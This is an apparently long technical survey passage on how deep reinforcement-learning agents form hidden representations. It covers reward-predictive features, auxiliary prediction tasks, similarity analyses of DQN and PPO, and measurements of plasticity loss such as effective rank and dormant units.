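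An agent that chooses at random receives an average reward of 0.5 per step in both C and D. With γ = 0.9, each state has value 5, so both actions in A and in B have value 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A network that predicts this policy's values perfectly can give A and B the same features.

The agent now improves its policy by always choosing a in D, which raises D's value to 10. The true action values become:

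| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 9 | 4.5 |
| State B | 4.5 | 9 |
| A and B merged, visited equally often | 6.75 | 6.75 |

With merged features, the agent cannot learn to choose a in A and b in B by training only its output weights. If the hidden layer is still learning, the new errors can make it represent the two states differently. If the layer is frozen, or was copied from an agent that only predicted the random policy's values, the agent cannot learn the better policy.

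TD learning's preference for preserved features does not solve the problem, because preservation is also defined for one policy. Under random behaviour, A and B both lead to C or D with equal probability, so features that merge A and B still predict their own expected next values accurately. Lehnert and Littman therefore considered a stricter condition, which requires the features to predict both the immediate reward and the expected next features for each action separately. They call features that meet this condition reward-predictive. Such features separate A from B, because action a leads to different states from A and B. If the condition holds exactly, the features can express the value of every policy that depends only on them. If it holds approximately, the value errors are proportional to the one-step prediction errors multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

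Features that predict the best policy's values avoid this difficulty within a single task, but may fail when the task changes. Lehnert and Littman learned features in one 100-square grid world and reused them unchanged in another with different barriers and goals. The value-predictive features had merged distant corners because they had similar values, and agents that used these features almost never found a good policy for the new grid. Agents that used reward-predictive features often found one from little data, because those features had mostly merged neighbouring squares.

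Reward-predictive features have limits too. In another test, an agent had to find the combination for a lock with three dials, one of which was broken and turned at random. The agent learned features that left out the broken dial. These features helped with a new lock that had the same dial broken, even though the combination was different and another dial turned the opposite way. When a different dial was broken, the agent learned more slowly with them than with no abstraction, because they left out a dial that now mattered.

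### The distance to deep networks

Each theorem simplifies a different part of the problem. The table compares them with the DQN of the previous section.

| | Features | Output weights | Policy while learning | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (convergence) | Fixed | Learned step by step | Fixed | Any in which the agent keeps returning to every state |
| Le Lan and colleagues (TD features) | Learned separately for each state | At their best values after every change in the features | Fixed | Transition matrix with a full set of real eigenvectors |
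| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer | Learned step by step | Random | A constructed family with quadratic structure |
| DQN | Several hidden layers | Learned step by step | Changes as the values change | Atari games |

Le Lan and colleagues' theorem assumes that each state's features change separately, so learning about one state cannot alter the features of another. This simplification matters most for distributed representations, because a deep network generalizes when learning about one state changes the features of others. In DQN, changing one convolutional filter changes the features of nearly every screen. Le Lan and colleagues name the extension to neural networks as future work. Li and colleagues' theorem allows a hidden unit to affect many states, but its proof requires rewards and transitions that depend on quadratic functions of the observation, and there is no reason to expect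 Breakout to meet that condition.

These theorems also do not determine what individual hidden units represent. Le Lan and colleagues' results specify only which patterns a layer can express as weighted sums of its units. Suppose the theorem predicts two features for the pair of rooms, a constant and the room feature, which is 1 in the first room and −1 in the second. A layer with exactly those two units fits the prediction. So does a layer whose units compute the sum and the difference of the two features, which makes one unit active only in the first room and the other only in the second. Both layers support exactly the same value functions, but a person inspecting them would describe their units differently.

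## Experiments that vary the training and compare the features

In cases the theorems do not cover, researchers can train several deep networks that differ in one respect, such as the objective or the type of hidden unit, and compare the results. Most such experiments compare only scores, but a few also compare the features.

### Atari with fixed features

One way to test whether an agent needs learned features is to build one without them. Liang and colleagues did this with the linear Atari agent discussed earlier as a rival to DQN. They started from an existing feature set that divides the screen into 224 tiles. For each tile and each of the console's 128 colours, a feature records whether the colour appears there. They then extended this feature set in three steps to imitate DQN's design.

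To capture relative position, they added features for pairs of colours at a given distance, such as yellow three tiles below red, wherever on the screen the pair appears. To capture movement, they compared the current screen with the one five frames earlier in the same way. Finally, to represent something closer to objects, they replaced single pixels with blobs, which are connected regions of one colour. They tuned these choices on nine games, including the four in the table. The scores are averages over 24 training runs.

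| Game | Relative position | Plus movement | Plus blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 7 | 15 | 47 |
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Q*bert | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 |
| Asterix | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 |

The final set has about 115 million possible yes-or-no features, most of which never occur in a given game. In Asterix, the blobs hurt performance, perhaps because the program merged separate objects into one.

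Liang and colleagues compared this linear agent with DQN on 49 games. Its median run beat DQN's published score in 21 games, and its best run did so in 32. DQN had reached 75% of the human tester's score in 29 games, while the linear agent's median run reached it in 20 and its best run in 34. Picking the best of 24 runs overstates the linear agent's performance, but DQN's scores were also inflated, since each came from a single run and used the best-scoring weights saved during that run. Liang and colleagues judged their agent probably slightly worse overall.

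The designers of the fixed features could study DQN's success, but their features still did poorly in some games. In Breakout, the linear agent scored 47 points after 200 million frames of training, whereas DQN scored 317 after much less training in the ablation described earlier. Liang and colleagues suggest that features for pairs of objects work poorly when a game requires a view of the whole screen. Breakout is therefore a better game than Pong in which to look for features that had to be learned.

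### Adding predictions to the objective

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) added three auxiliary tasks to an agent that learned a policy and a value function with one shared network. The resulting agent is called UNREAL.

Pixel control, the most unusual of the three tasks, divides the image into a 20 × 20 grid and defines a reward for each cell, equal to how much the cell's pixels change from one frame to the next. The network learns action values for all 400 of these rewards. The agent never uses these values to choose actions; they affect its behavior only because their errors change the shared hidden layers. In the reward prediction task, the network sees three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half the training examples end in a reward, although rewards are rare in the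 game. This skewed sampling would distort a value function, but the prediction is used only to shape the features. In the third task, the network trains its value function further on stored experience.

On 13 levels of a three-dimensional maze game, UNREAL's mean score was 87% of a human expert's, compared with 54% for the original agent, and its median was 92%, compared with 45%. UNREAL matched the original agent's best performance with about a tenth as much experience.

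Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control, predicting the next change in the pixels, and reconstructing the image as auxiliary tasks on three maze levels. Pixel control worked best. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than using no auxiliary task, perhaps because the agent devoted features to irrelevant parts of the image. In the Dreamer agent, by contrast, reconstruction contributed more than reward and value prediction. The two agents differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the effect of reconstruction on features evidently varies between agents.

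Jaderberg and colleagues presented the network's activations in a video but did not measure what the features represented. The scores show that the extra tasks helped the agent, but not which features caused the improvement.

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, had the network predict its own future activations. An encoder turns the screen into a pattern, and a second network predicts, from that pattern and the next five actions, the patterns that the next five screens will produce. Training increases the cosine similarity between each predicted pattern and the actual one. (Cosine similarity is the overlap of two patterns divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal.)

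An encoder can trivially satisfy this objective by giving every screen the same pattern, which makes prediction easy. Thrun's chess network had a similar problem. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore computed the target patterns with a copy of the encoder that the prediction error could not change directly. When they let the error change the targets as well, the median score on 26 Atari games fell from 0.415 to 0.278, where 1 is the human score. When they replaced cosine similarity with squared distance, it fell to 0.040, close to random play.

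Each agent had only 100,000 steps of experience per game, or about two hours of play. The median score of 0.415 was 55% higher than the previous best. The same underlying agent, trained with the same random shifts and colour changes to its images but without self-prediction, had a median of 0.346. Adding self-prediction therefore raised the median by 20% and the mean by 47%. When the agent predicted only one step ahead, its median was 0.301, lower than without prediction, although its mean was higher. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that a handful of games can determine the median. Their analysis compares scores and does not describe the features.

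In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called MR.Q, with one shared network, on a large collection of control tasks. From the current pattern and action, MR.Q predicts the next pattern, the reward and whether the episode will end. It uses these predictions only to shape its features, whereas agents with a world model often use them to plan. After 10 million steps, MR.Q matched or beat Newt, a recent agent with a world model, in all ten groups of tasks.

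They attribute this to MR.Q's representation, but in one of their controls, a simplified agent without the encoder also matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks, so beating Newt does not require predictive features. The simplified agent's policy and value networks received the raw state directly, along with a numerical code for the task's written instructions. MR.Q did better than this agent in three of the four groups and about equally well in the fourth.

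A cleaner comparison in the same paper uses PPO on two simulated robots. Larger networks helped ordinary PPO little or not at all. Adding the predictions improved PPO at all four network sizes. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also analysed the geometry of the representation, meaning how the patterns for different states lie relative to one another.

According to *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), agents that learn features by predicting the environment's dynamics now match or beat agents with a full world model, such as DreamerV3. But *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. It conjectures that the extra task helps a value network retain information when rewards are uninformative, but interferes when they are informative enough.

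### Six properties of a representation

In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) measured the features themselves. They trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a small maze from images that showed the agent's position but not the goal. They then froze the hidden layers, attached a new value network, and trained it to reach a different goal. They counted a representation as good if the new value network learned faster than a whole network trained from scratch.

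The agents differed in their auxiliary task, if they had one, and in their hidden units. Some used 32 ReLUs. Others used an activation function called FTA, which represents each of 32 learned quantities with 20 bins, only a few of which are active at a time, like tile coding applied to learned inputs. There were 150 trained representations and 173 goals, or 25,950 combinations.

The type of hidden unit mattered more than the auxiliary task. Nearly all the FTA representations helped with every goal. ReLU representations often did very well on goals similar to the original one, but on dissimilar goals many did worse than starting from scratch. Networks with 640 ReLUs showed the same pattern, so FTA's advantage did not come merely from having more features. No auxiliary task was best for both types of unit. Predicting successor features (the discounted sum of expected future activations) gave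 some of the best FTA representations and some of the worst ReLU ones.

No representation helped when the new value function was linear. The new network needed hidden layers of its own to combine the old features. Treating the last hidden layer as the network's representation can therefore be misleading, because features useful for a new task may need further processing before a weighted sum can use them.

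Wang and colleagues then measured six properties of each representation. Two of the definitions need some explanation. Complexity reduction depends on the average, over pairs of states, of

|V(s) − V(s′)| / ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖

where the denominator is the distance between the two patterns. If this ratio is small, values change gently from one pattern to another, so the value network has an easier function to learn. Diversity is high when states with similar values can still have different patterns. Suppose one square is three steps to the left of the goal and another is three steps to the right. They have the same value, and a representation specialised for this goal could give them the same pattern. If the goal then moves to the left, the new value network cannot tell them apart.

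| Property | What a high score means | Level in the best representations |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | Values change little relative to the distance between patterns | High |
| Dynamics awareness | A state's pattern is closer to its successor's than to a random state's | Medium to high |
| Diversity | States with similar values can have different patterns | Medium |
| Orthogonality | Patterns for different states overlap little | Medium |
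| Sparsity | Few units are active in any one state | Medium |
| Non-interference | Updates do little damage to predictions for other states | Not singled out |

The best representations never had extreme values of the measured properties. For orthogonality, this fits the earlier point that removing all overlap also removes generalization. Among ReLU networks, transfer was clearly worse when complexity reduction or diversity was low, but it had no clear relationship with sparsity.

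The measure of complexity reduction depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were ten times larger and the value network's incoming weights were ten times smaller, the values would be the same but the ratio would fall to a tenth. Every FTA network scored higher on this measure than every ReLU network, and some of that gap may reflect the different ranges of their activations. The study is also correlational. Wang and colleagues did not change one property while holding the others constant, so a high score may accompany good transfer without causing it.

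They repeated the analysis with Rainbow agents on three Atari games, transferring frozen features from each game's default mode to its other modes, which change things such as traffic speed. The trained features generally helped, while with random features the agent generally learned nothing. Complexity reduction was again high, but dynamics awareness was medium to low, and training had reduced dynamics awareness in two of the three games. Complexity reduction is therefore the best supported of the six properties, though the evidence for it comes from only one maze and three games.

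### States that are the same up to a change of actions

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) use a kind of state abstraction not included in the earlier table to study which states a network treats as alike. None of the six properties identifies these states.

Their example is a two-by-two grid in which the agent can move up, down, left or right and earns a reward for reaching the top-right square. The top-left and bottom-right squares are both one step from the goal, but the agent must go right from the first and up from the second. An abstraction that requires the same action to have the same effect therefore cannot merge them.

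An MDP homomorphism can merge them because it allows actions to change names along with states. (The full definition is broader, but symmetries like this one are the kind used here.) Imagine folding the grid along the diagonal from the bottom-left square to the goal. This exchanges the other two squares, and it also exchanges "up" with "right" and "down" with "left". Write g for this exchange. It is a symmetry of the task if

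P(s′ | s, a) = P(g(s′) | g(s), g(a)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), g(a))

for all states and actions, where P is the probability of the next state. In words, exchanging the names of the states and actions leaves the transitions and rewards as they were. Going up from the bottom-right square reaches the goal, and so does going right from the top-left one. The original task has 16 action values (four squares with four actions each). The symmetry pairs them off, leaving only eight to learn.

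Equivalent states have the same value under the best policy, but they may require different actions. The loosest abstraction in the earlier table groups states by their best action. For example, "up" is a best action in both the bottom-left square and the bottom-right square, although they are different distances from the goal (two steps and one step). A network could in principle organise its patterns in either way, and Halvagal and colleagues investigated which one DQN and PPO tend to learn.

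### Comparing patterns of activity

Their method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. They show the network every state, record the activations in a layer, and subtract the average pattern to remove activity common to all states. They then compute the cosine similarity between every pair of states. If pairs from the same group are more similar on average than pairs overall, the layer reflects that grouping to some extent.

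The method compares relations between states rather than individual units, so it works even if two networks have entirely different hidden units. For the same reason, it can only show that the patterns fit one grouping better than another, and cannot identify a "distance to goal" unit or an "up" unit.

The main test was a branching maze that earlier researchers had used to study mice. Reaching the goal took six two-way choices. The agents saw an image of the maze from above and received a reward of 1 at the goal. The DQN and PPO networks had identical hidden layers and differed only in their outputs. Both learned to solve the maze.

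In the trained DQN, equivalent states had similar patterns, while states that merely shared a best action did not have especially similar ones. PPO showed the reverse. In this experiment, PPO's value function shared its hidden layers with the policy and estimated values less accurately than DQN did. Halvagal and colleagues infer that the policy's training signal dominated the shared layers. An AlphaGo-style network with shared layers may therefore learn features that suit one of its two outputs much better than the other.

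DQN's linear output layer limits this grouping, because two states with exactly the same pattern in the last hidden layer would produce the same action. In 38% of the maze's equivalent pairs, the best actions differ, so their patterns cannot be identical. They can still be very similar, because a good and a bad action differ little in value compared with a state near the goal and one far away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step in the wrong direction and back delays the reward by two steps, which reduces the value by only 2%.

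"MDP homomorphism" may also be the wrong name for what DQN learned. Equivalent states have equal values, and Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that in this maze, grouping states by value gives the same groups as grouping them by symmetry. A network that represented only the distance to the goal would produce much the same result without representing the symmetry. Separating the two explanations would require a task with many states that have equal values but are not equivalent.

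### Checks on the comparison

The two groupings overlap, which could have distorted the result. Of all pairs of states, 2.4% are equivalent and 30% share a best action. Among equivalent pairs, 62% also share a best action. But only 5% of pairs that share a best action are equivalent, so PPO's grouping by action cannot be a side effect of grouping equivalent states.

Halvagal and colleagues use the same figures to explain why DQN showed a little extra similarity between states with the same best action. The overlap seems too small to explain this, since 95% of pairs with the same best action are not equivalent. PPO's result is also somewhat puzzling, because equivalent pairs share a best action about twice as often as pairs in general. A network organised purely by action should therefore have given equivalent pairs more similar patterns than average. PPO did not, which suggests that its features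 depend on more than the action.

DQN and PPO also differ in their data, because only DQN replays old experience. To separate this from the effect of the objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA, which learns action values like DQN, but only from its current policy, like PPO. The SARSA agent grouped equivalent states, so learning values appears to matter more than replaying old data.

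They ran this test in a smaller maze, where they also retrained DQN and PPO. To help SARSA learn, they gave it extra rewards based on the agent's distance from the goal. Equivalent states are equally far from the goal, so these rewards may have encouraged the grouping they were testing for.

The same difference appeared more weakly in two other environments. In pole balancing, Halvagal and colleagues compared each state with its mirror image, where the cart and pole are displaced and moving in the opposite direction. Only DQN gave mirrored states more similar patterns than random pairs, but both networks grouped states by action. In Pong, where they flipped the screen from top to bottom, DQN's patterns for mirrored states were only slightly more similar than those for random pairs. PPO grouped states by action mainly in the layers closest to its policy output. These results suggest that the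 contrast in the maze is a tendency that not every DQN or PPO network follows.

### Does the grouping help with a new game?

If DQN's features reflect the structure of an environment, they might be more useful than PPO's in another environment with similar structure. To test this, Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and trained them on a second game. They classed Breakout and Space Invaders as having vertical symmetry and Pong as having horizontal symmetry. The table gives the average score in the second game over three random seeds, first without and then with earlier training on the other game.

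| First game, then second game | Same type of symmetry | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, then Breakout | Yes | 4.2 → 5.5 | 5.1 → 5.1 |
| Breakout, then Space Invaders | Yes | 19.3 → 19.3 | 15.7 → 15.2 |
| Pong, then Breakout | No | 4.2 → 4.9 | 5.1 → 4.7 |
| Pong, then Space Invaders | No | 19.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 16.8 |
| Breakout, then Pong | No | 11.8 → 12.7 | 2.1 → −1.7 |
| Space Invaders, then Pong | No | 11.8 → 5.9 | 2.1 → −2.1 |

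DQN improved more often than PPO, but only two of its six changes exceeded the standard deviation of its scores without pretraining. These were a gain in Breakout and a large loss in Pong, both after pretraining on Space Invaders. Halvagal and colleagues link the loss to the change from vertical to horizontal symmetry. But the symmetry also changes between Breakout and Pong, and DQN's average score rose slightly with transfer in either direction between those games. In a single-seed test where the agents trained on the first game for 200 million steps instead, transfer was neutral or negative.

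So there is at most weak evidence that features organised by symmetry transfer better. Halvagal and colleagues describe the result as a correlation and propose testing the idea more directly by training PPO with an auxiliary task that makes it group equivalent states, then checking whether its transfer improves.

They also note that the analysis assumes each observation corresponds to one state, so it does not directly apply to agents that need memory. They used only cosine similarity and did not test agents with world models or several other common methods. They add that no theory yet predicts which symmetries a given algorithm will learn.

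### Language models

Halvagal and colleagues also applied similarity analysis to the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They described a maze of 15 locations in the prompt and asked the model to find its way to a goal, without training it on the task. Locations with the same best action produced similar activations in all six formats used to describe the maze.

Grouping by symmetry was clear when the prompt drew the maze as a tree of text characters, and weaker when the prompt listed the connections in order from the root. When the list was in random order, equivalent locations were hardly more similar than locations at the same depth of the tree. The comparison with depth is useful because locations at the same depth have the same indentation in the drawing, which alone could make their activations similar. The results show that one fixed set of weights can group the same states differently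 depending on how the prompt describes them. Whether reinforcement learning caused the grouping by action is unknown, because the experiment did not include the model from before that training.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) did compare language models before and after further training, though they measured a different quantity. They studied four before-and-after pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. The further training was PPO or GRPO in three pairs and direct preference optimisation (DPO) in the fourth. DPO trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, instead of continually generating new answers and scoring them.

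In these models, each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of these contributions mattered. If O is a component's output and H is the input of a later component, the score of the connection is

−∇L(H)·O

where ∇L(H) is the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to H. This approximates how much the loss would change if O were missing from H. The loss measures how well the model predicts the words of its own answer. They used only mathematics questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly, with answers of similar length.

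The average size of these scores generally rose after PPO or GRPO. On grade-school problems, with the longest excerpts tested, it rose by 13% in a DeepSeek model trained with GRPO and by 20% in a Mistral model trained with PPO. It fell by 1% in the DPO pair. After PPO or GRPO, importance was also less concentrated in a few connections, and the pattern varied more from question to question. Some results were reversed with very short excerpts.

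Zhang and colleagues call the average score "activation intensity", but the name is misleading because the score multiplies activations by a gradient. It can rise when the loss becomes more sensitive to a connection, even if the activations are no larger. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to the fresh answers that PPO and GRPO generate during training, and report that changing how randomly the model sampled those answers had effects consistent with this explanation. But the DPO pair also came from a different starting model, so comparing the four pairs alone cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model.

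These measurements show how widely a model spreads its computation, but not which concepts its activations represent. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that training with PPO or GRPO might shift language models towards grouping situations by action and weaken structure that helps them generalise. They leave it to future work to test this with a similarity analysis of the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

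## Measurements of how representations degrade during training

Most of the comparisons so far looked at networks after training, but researchers have also measured hidden layers repeatedly while agents learn. They have often found that a value network uses fewer of its hidden units as training goes on, or fewer independent combinations of them. Many of these networks also become worse at learning, but researchers still dispute whether one change causes the other.

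### Why moving targets can damage features

Because the agent's policy and the TD targets keep changing, a value network must fit a long series of functions. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this could harm the features. Training tends to produce similar hidden-layer activations for inputs with similar targets. In a game where the agent has not yet found any reward, every target is close to zero, so the network can fit them all with nearly the same activations for every screen. When the agent earns a reward, the network must give different values to screens whose activations are almost the same.

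Networks that make the same predictions can differ in how easily they learn new ones. Lyle and colleagues compare two networks that output zero in every state, one because its output weights are zero although its hidden units are active, and the other because every hidden ReLU receives a negative input and outputs zero. The first network starts learning at its first error. The second cannot learn, because an error changes neither its output weights, whose inputs are all zero, nor its hidden weights, since the slope of a ReLU is zero for negative inputs.

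A network's plasticity is its ability to keep learning. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) say in *AltNet* that a network has lost plasticity when training no longer improves its performance as effectively as it would a freshly initialised network's.

### Effective rank

Suppose we show a network many states and stack the patterns φ(s) in a table, with one row per state and one column for each of d hidden units. The table's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, measure how far the patterns extend along each of d perpendicular directions. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the effective rank as the smallest k for which

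(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

In other words, it is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the total.

In the two-state example from the first section, the patterns were (1,1,0) for A and (1,0,1) for B. The nonzero singular values are 1.73 and 1. The larger one makes up 63% of the total, so the effective rank is 2. If training changes B's pattern to (1,1,0.01), the singular values become 2.00 and 0.007, the larger one makes up 99.6% of the total, and the effective rank falls to 1. A linear output can still give A a value of 1 and B a value of 0, but only with a weight of −100 on the third unit. Learning this difference by training the output weights would take about 20,000 times as many updates as before, because learning speed along each direction is proportional to the square of its singular value.

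Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on stored Atari games without letting it collect new experience, which is called offline reinforcement learning. After an initial period, the effective rank of a 512-unit layer fell, often to between 20 and 100. Four times as much data did not prevent the fall. Scores generally declined along with the rank. When the agent collected its own experience, the rank fell sooner if the network made more updates per step.

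To find the cause, they changed one part of the training at a time. The rank still fell when they fixed the policy, and when they reset the network to random weights before training on each new set of targets. It did not fall when they trained the network on complete returns, so they attributed the drop to bootstrapping.

They also analysed simplified models of the process. In one of these, each round of training fits the current targets imperfectly. After k rounds, a matrix relates the rewards to the values, and in the simplest case its singular values have the form

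1 + s + s² + … + s^(k−1)

with a different s between 0 and 1 for each direction. After one round, every direction has size 1. After many rounds, a direction with s = 0.9 has size 10 and one with s = 0.1 has size 1.1, so a few directions come to dominate. But correct values have some of this imbalance too. If every round fitted its targets perfectly, the matrix would approach the successor representation, whose directions also differ in size. Some of the fall in rank may therefore be a sign of progress.

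Kumar and colleagues then added a penalty on the gap between the largest and smallest singular values. The penalty improved offline DQN in all 16 Atari games they tested, by a median of 74.5%. When agents collected their own experience, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty treated a symptom rather than the root cause.

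### Testing the ability to learn

Effective rank measures only indirectly whether a network can still learn. Lyle and colleagues tested this ability by measuring how well networks could fit new targets in a fixed number of updates. They trained each network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network. They then switched to the outputs of another random network and continued training, for 30 sets of targets in all. The remaining error grew from one set to the next, most in small networks, but networks with about a million weights learned later targets better than earlier ones.

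In one Atari experiment, copies of DQN, Rainbow and a third agent were saved at various points in training, and each copy was given 50,000 updates to fit new random targets. On average, later copies fit the targets modestly less well in most games.

Lyle and colleagues also measured rank, but they counted the singular values above a fixed size, so their measure falls if all the activations shrink together. This measure fell consistently only in games with rare rewards. In games where Rainbow did not reach human level, the agents with low rank scored less than half the human average, and those with high rank tended to do better. They concluded that a high enough rank appears to be necessary for progress but not sufficient.

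The comparison between games is weak evidence that low rank causes failure. An agent that never finds a reward has only zeros to predict, so its low rank may be a result of its failure. The timing within a run is more informative. In a version of Pong with rarer rewards, one agent's rank collapsed, and the agent began to improve only after its rank recovered. But this was a single run, which Lyle and colleagues described as unlucky.

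They also tried to prevent the damage by adding ten outputs to the network and training each to reproduce, on a larger scale, the values it had given before training began. This forces the hidden layers to keep some of their initial variety. The method greatly improved Rainbow in Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which DQN had scored nothing. It similarly improved a variant of DQN that explored only by taking occasional random actions, so poor exploration had not been the only obstacle. Attaching fixed random features to the last hidden layer did not help, which suggests that the extra outputs work by changing how every layer learns. The method slowed learning in some other games, including Asteroids. In the games where it had hurt performance, doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced, eliminated or reversed the harm.

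### Early experience and resets

An agent's first experiences may also influence it too much. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) tested an extreme case with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that learns action values and a policy together. A simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, and SAC then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. The agent then trained normally but had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

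In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step learned poorly. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights, which improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not learn from them.

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues reinitialised part of the network at regular intervals and kept the stored experience. With these resets, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) rose from 0.380 to 0.478 for the self-predictive Atari agent of Schwarzer and colleagues, on a scale where 1 is the human score. It rose from 501 to 656 for SAC on simulated control tasks, and from 569 to 762 for an agent that learned such tasks from images. Scores dropped after each reset but in some tasks recovered within a few thousand steps.

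In the Atari agent, only the final linear layer was reset, which initially left the representation φ(s) unchanged. The improvement in performance suggests that the output weights were part of the problem, although new output weights also change the gradients that reach the hidden layers.

The temporary drop in performance after a reset could be dangerous for a real robot. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid it with two networks. One acts while the other, freshly reset, learns from their shared experience, and later they swap roles. Averaged over training, this agent did about 12% better than one with ordinary resets and 38% better than SAC without resets.

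### Dormant units

Restarting individual hidden units is a much older idea. Anderson's 1992 paper *Q-Learning with Hidden-Unit Restarting* returned to pole balancing with a network of 20 hidden units, each of which responded only to states near its centre. When the TD error was unusually large and no unit responded strongly to the current state, the program chose the unit with the smallest outgoing weights, moved its centre to the current state, and set one of its outgoing weights to the error.

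With restarts, all 30 runs learned to balance the pole for half an hour of simulated time, after an average of 3,303 failures. Without restarts, 28 runs succeeded, after an average of 4,923 failures. Anderson had tuned the learning rates for the version without restarts, which makes the improvement more convincing. Some units needed 15 to 20 restarts before they became more useful than another unit. Anderson aimed to speed up learning and did not report a decline in the network's ability to learn.

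Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured inactive units in modern agents. If h_i(s) is the activation of unit i in state s, and the layer has H units, the unit's dormancy score is

E|h_i(s)| / [(1/H) Σ_k E|h_k(s)|]

where E is the average over states. The score is therefore the unit's average activity divided by the layer's average. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. Suppose four units have average activations of 2.00, 1.50, 0.48 and 0.02. The layer's average is 1, so these are also their scores, and with a threshold of 0.1 only the last unit is dormant.

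The share of dormant units rose steadily as DQN trained, and Sokar and colleagues traced this mainly to the moving targets. In an image classification task with fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time, but it jumped whenever they shuffled the labels. DQN also accumulated dormant units when they trained it on a fixed set of stored games, but not when they also used fixed random targets. Shuffling labels involves no bootstrapping, so dormancy and low rank do not seem to have quite the same origin.

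Units that became dormant tended to stay dormant. Removing them during training did not change the agent's score, so the network was effectively smaller than its full number of units. It was also harder to train. Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant units to imitate a successful agent. Its performance got worse as training continued, while a new network kept improving.

The ReDo method periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. If the units were completely silent, this leaves the network's output unchanged. ReDo prevented DQN's performance from collapsing when the network was updated more often, and it worked better than resetting a whole layer. Resetting randomly chosen units or the most active ones in the same way made performance collapse.

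A unit with a low dormancy score can still be useful. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a hidden unit whose activation is 2 in the 1% of states where the battery is about to die, and 0 in all other states. Its average activation is 0.02, the same as the dormant unit's in the example above, but its output may keep the robot from running out of power. With a threshold of zero, ReDo would leave such a unit alone. Sokar and colleagues usually set the threshold at 0.1 because that gave better scores.

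Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that the problem also occurs outside value networks. They trained networks on thousands of tasks in succession, each of which required telling two classes of photographs apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. Networks trained with standard methods also lost plasticity in the paper's reinforcement learning problems. Their remedy, which resembles Anderson's, is to keep reinitialising a small fraction of the less-used hidden units during training.

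### Do the measures explain failure?

*An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether low rank and poor performance occur together in many kinds of agent, as they should if low rank causes poor performance. It used stored data from Atari and other environments. Among agents that used one algorithm, one small batch size and a few learning rates, those with higher rank scored higher. When the study included more models and a much wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Changing the activation function or adding an auxiliary task could raise the rank without improving the score.

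The significance of a low rank also depends on when it occurs, and early in training it can be harmless. According to Gulcehre and colleagues, deep Q-networks first learn simple behaviours, which require few directions, and the rank drops to a minimum. They then learn more complex behaviours that earn higher returns. Only some runs go on to a third phase, in which the networks lose the capacity to represent what they need.

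Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), reports that feature rank sometimes rose while the network became worse at fitting the outputs of random networks, a test of its ability to learn.

*PRIME* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains three simulated drones that share one policy network to provide communications after a disaster, while the users' needs change eight times during training. The paper compares a standard multi-agent version of PPO with two versions that restart hidden units. One restarts every unit with low activity. The other, PRIME, restarts such a unit only if the training gradients for its weights are also small.

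| | Effective rank | Dormant units | Return, changing needs | Return, fixed needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts | 8–10 | 40–45% | 58.1 | 83.4 |
| PRIME | 7–8 | 10–20% | 72.6 | 78.4 |
| Restarts by activity alone | 5–6 | 15–30% | 39.4 | 50.6 |

In training with changing needs, the network without restarts had the highest rank but earned less than PRIME. The version that restarted units by activity alone had fewer dormant units than the network without restarts, but it performed worst of all. With fixed needs, the network without restarts performed best, although 40 to 45% of its units were dormant there too.

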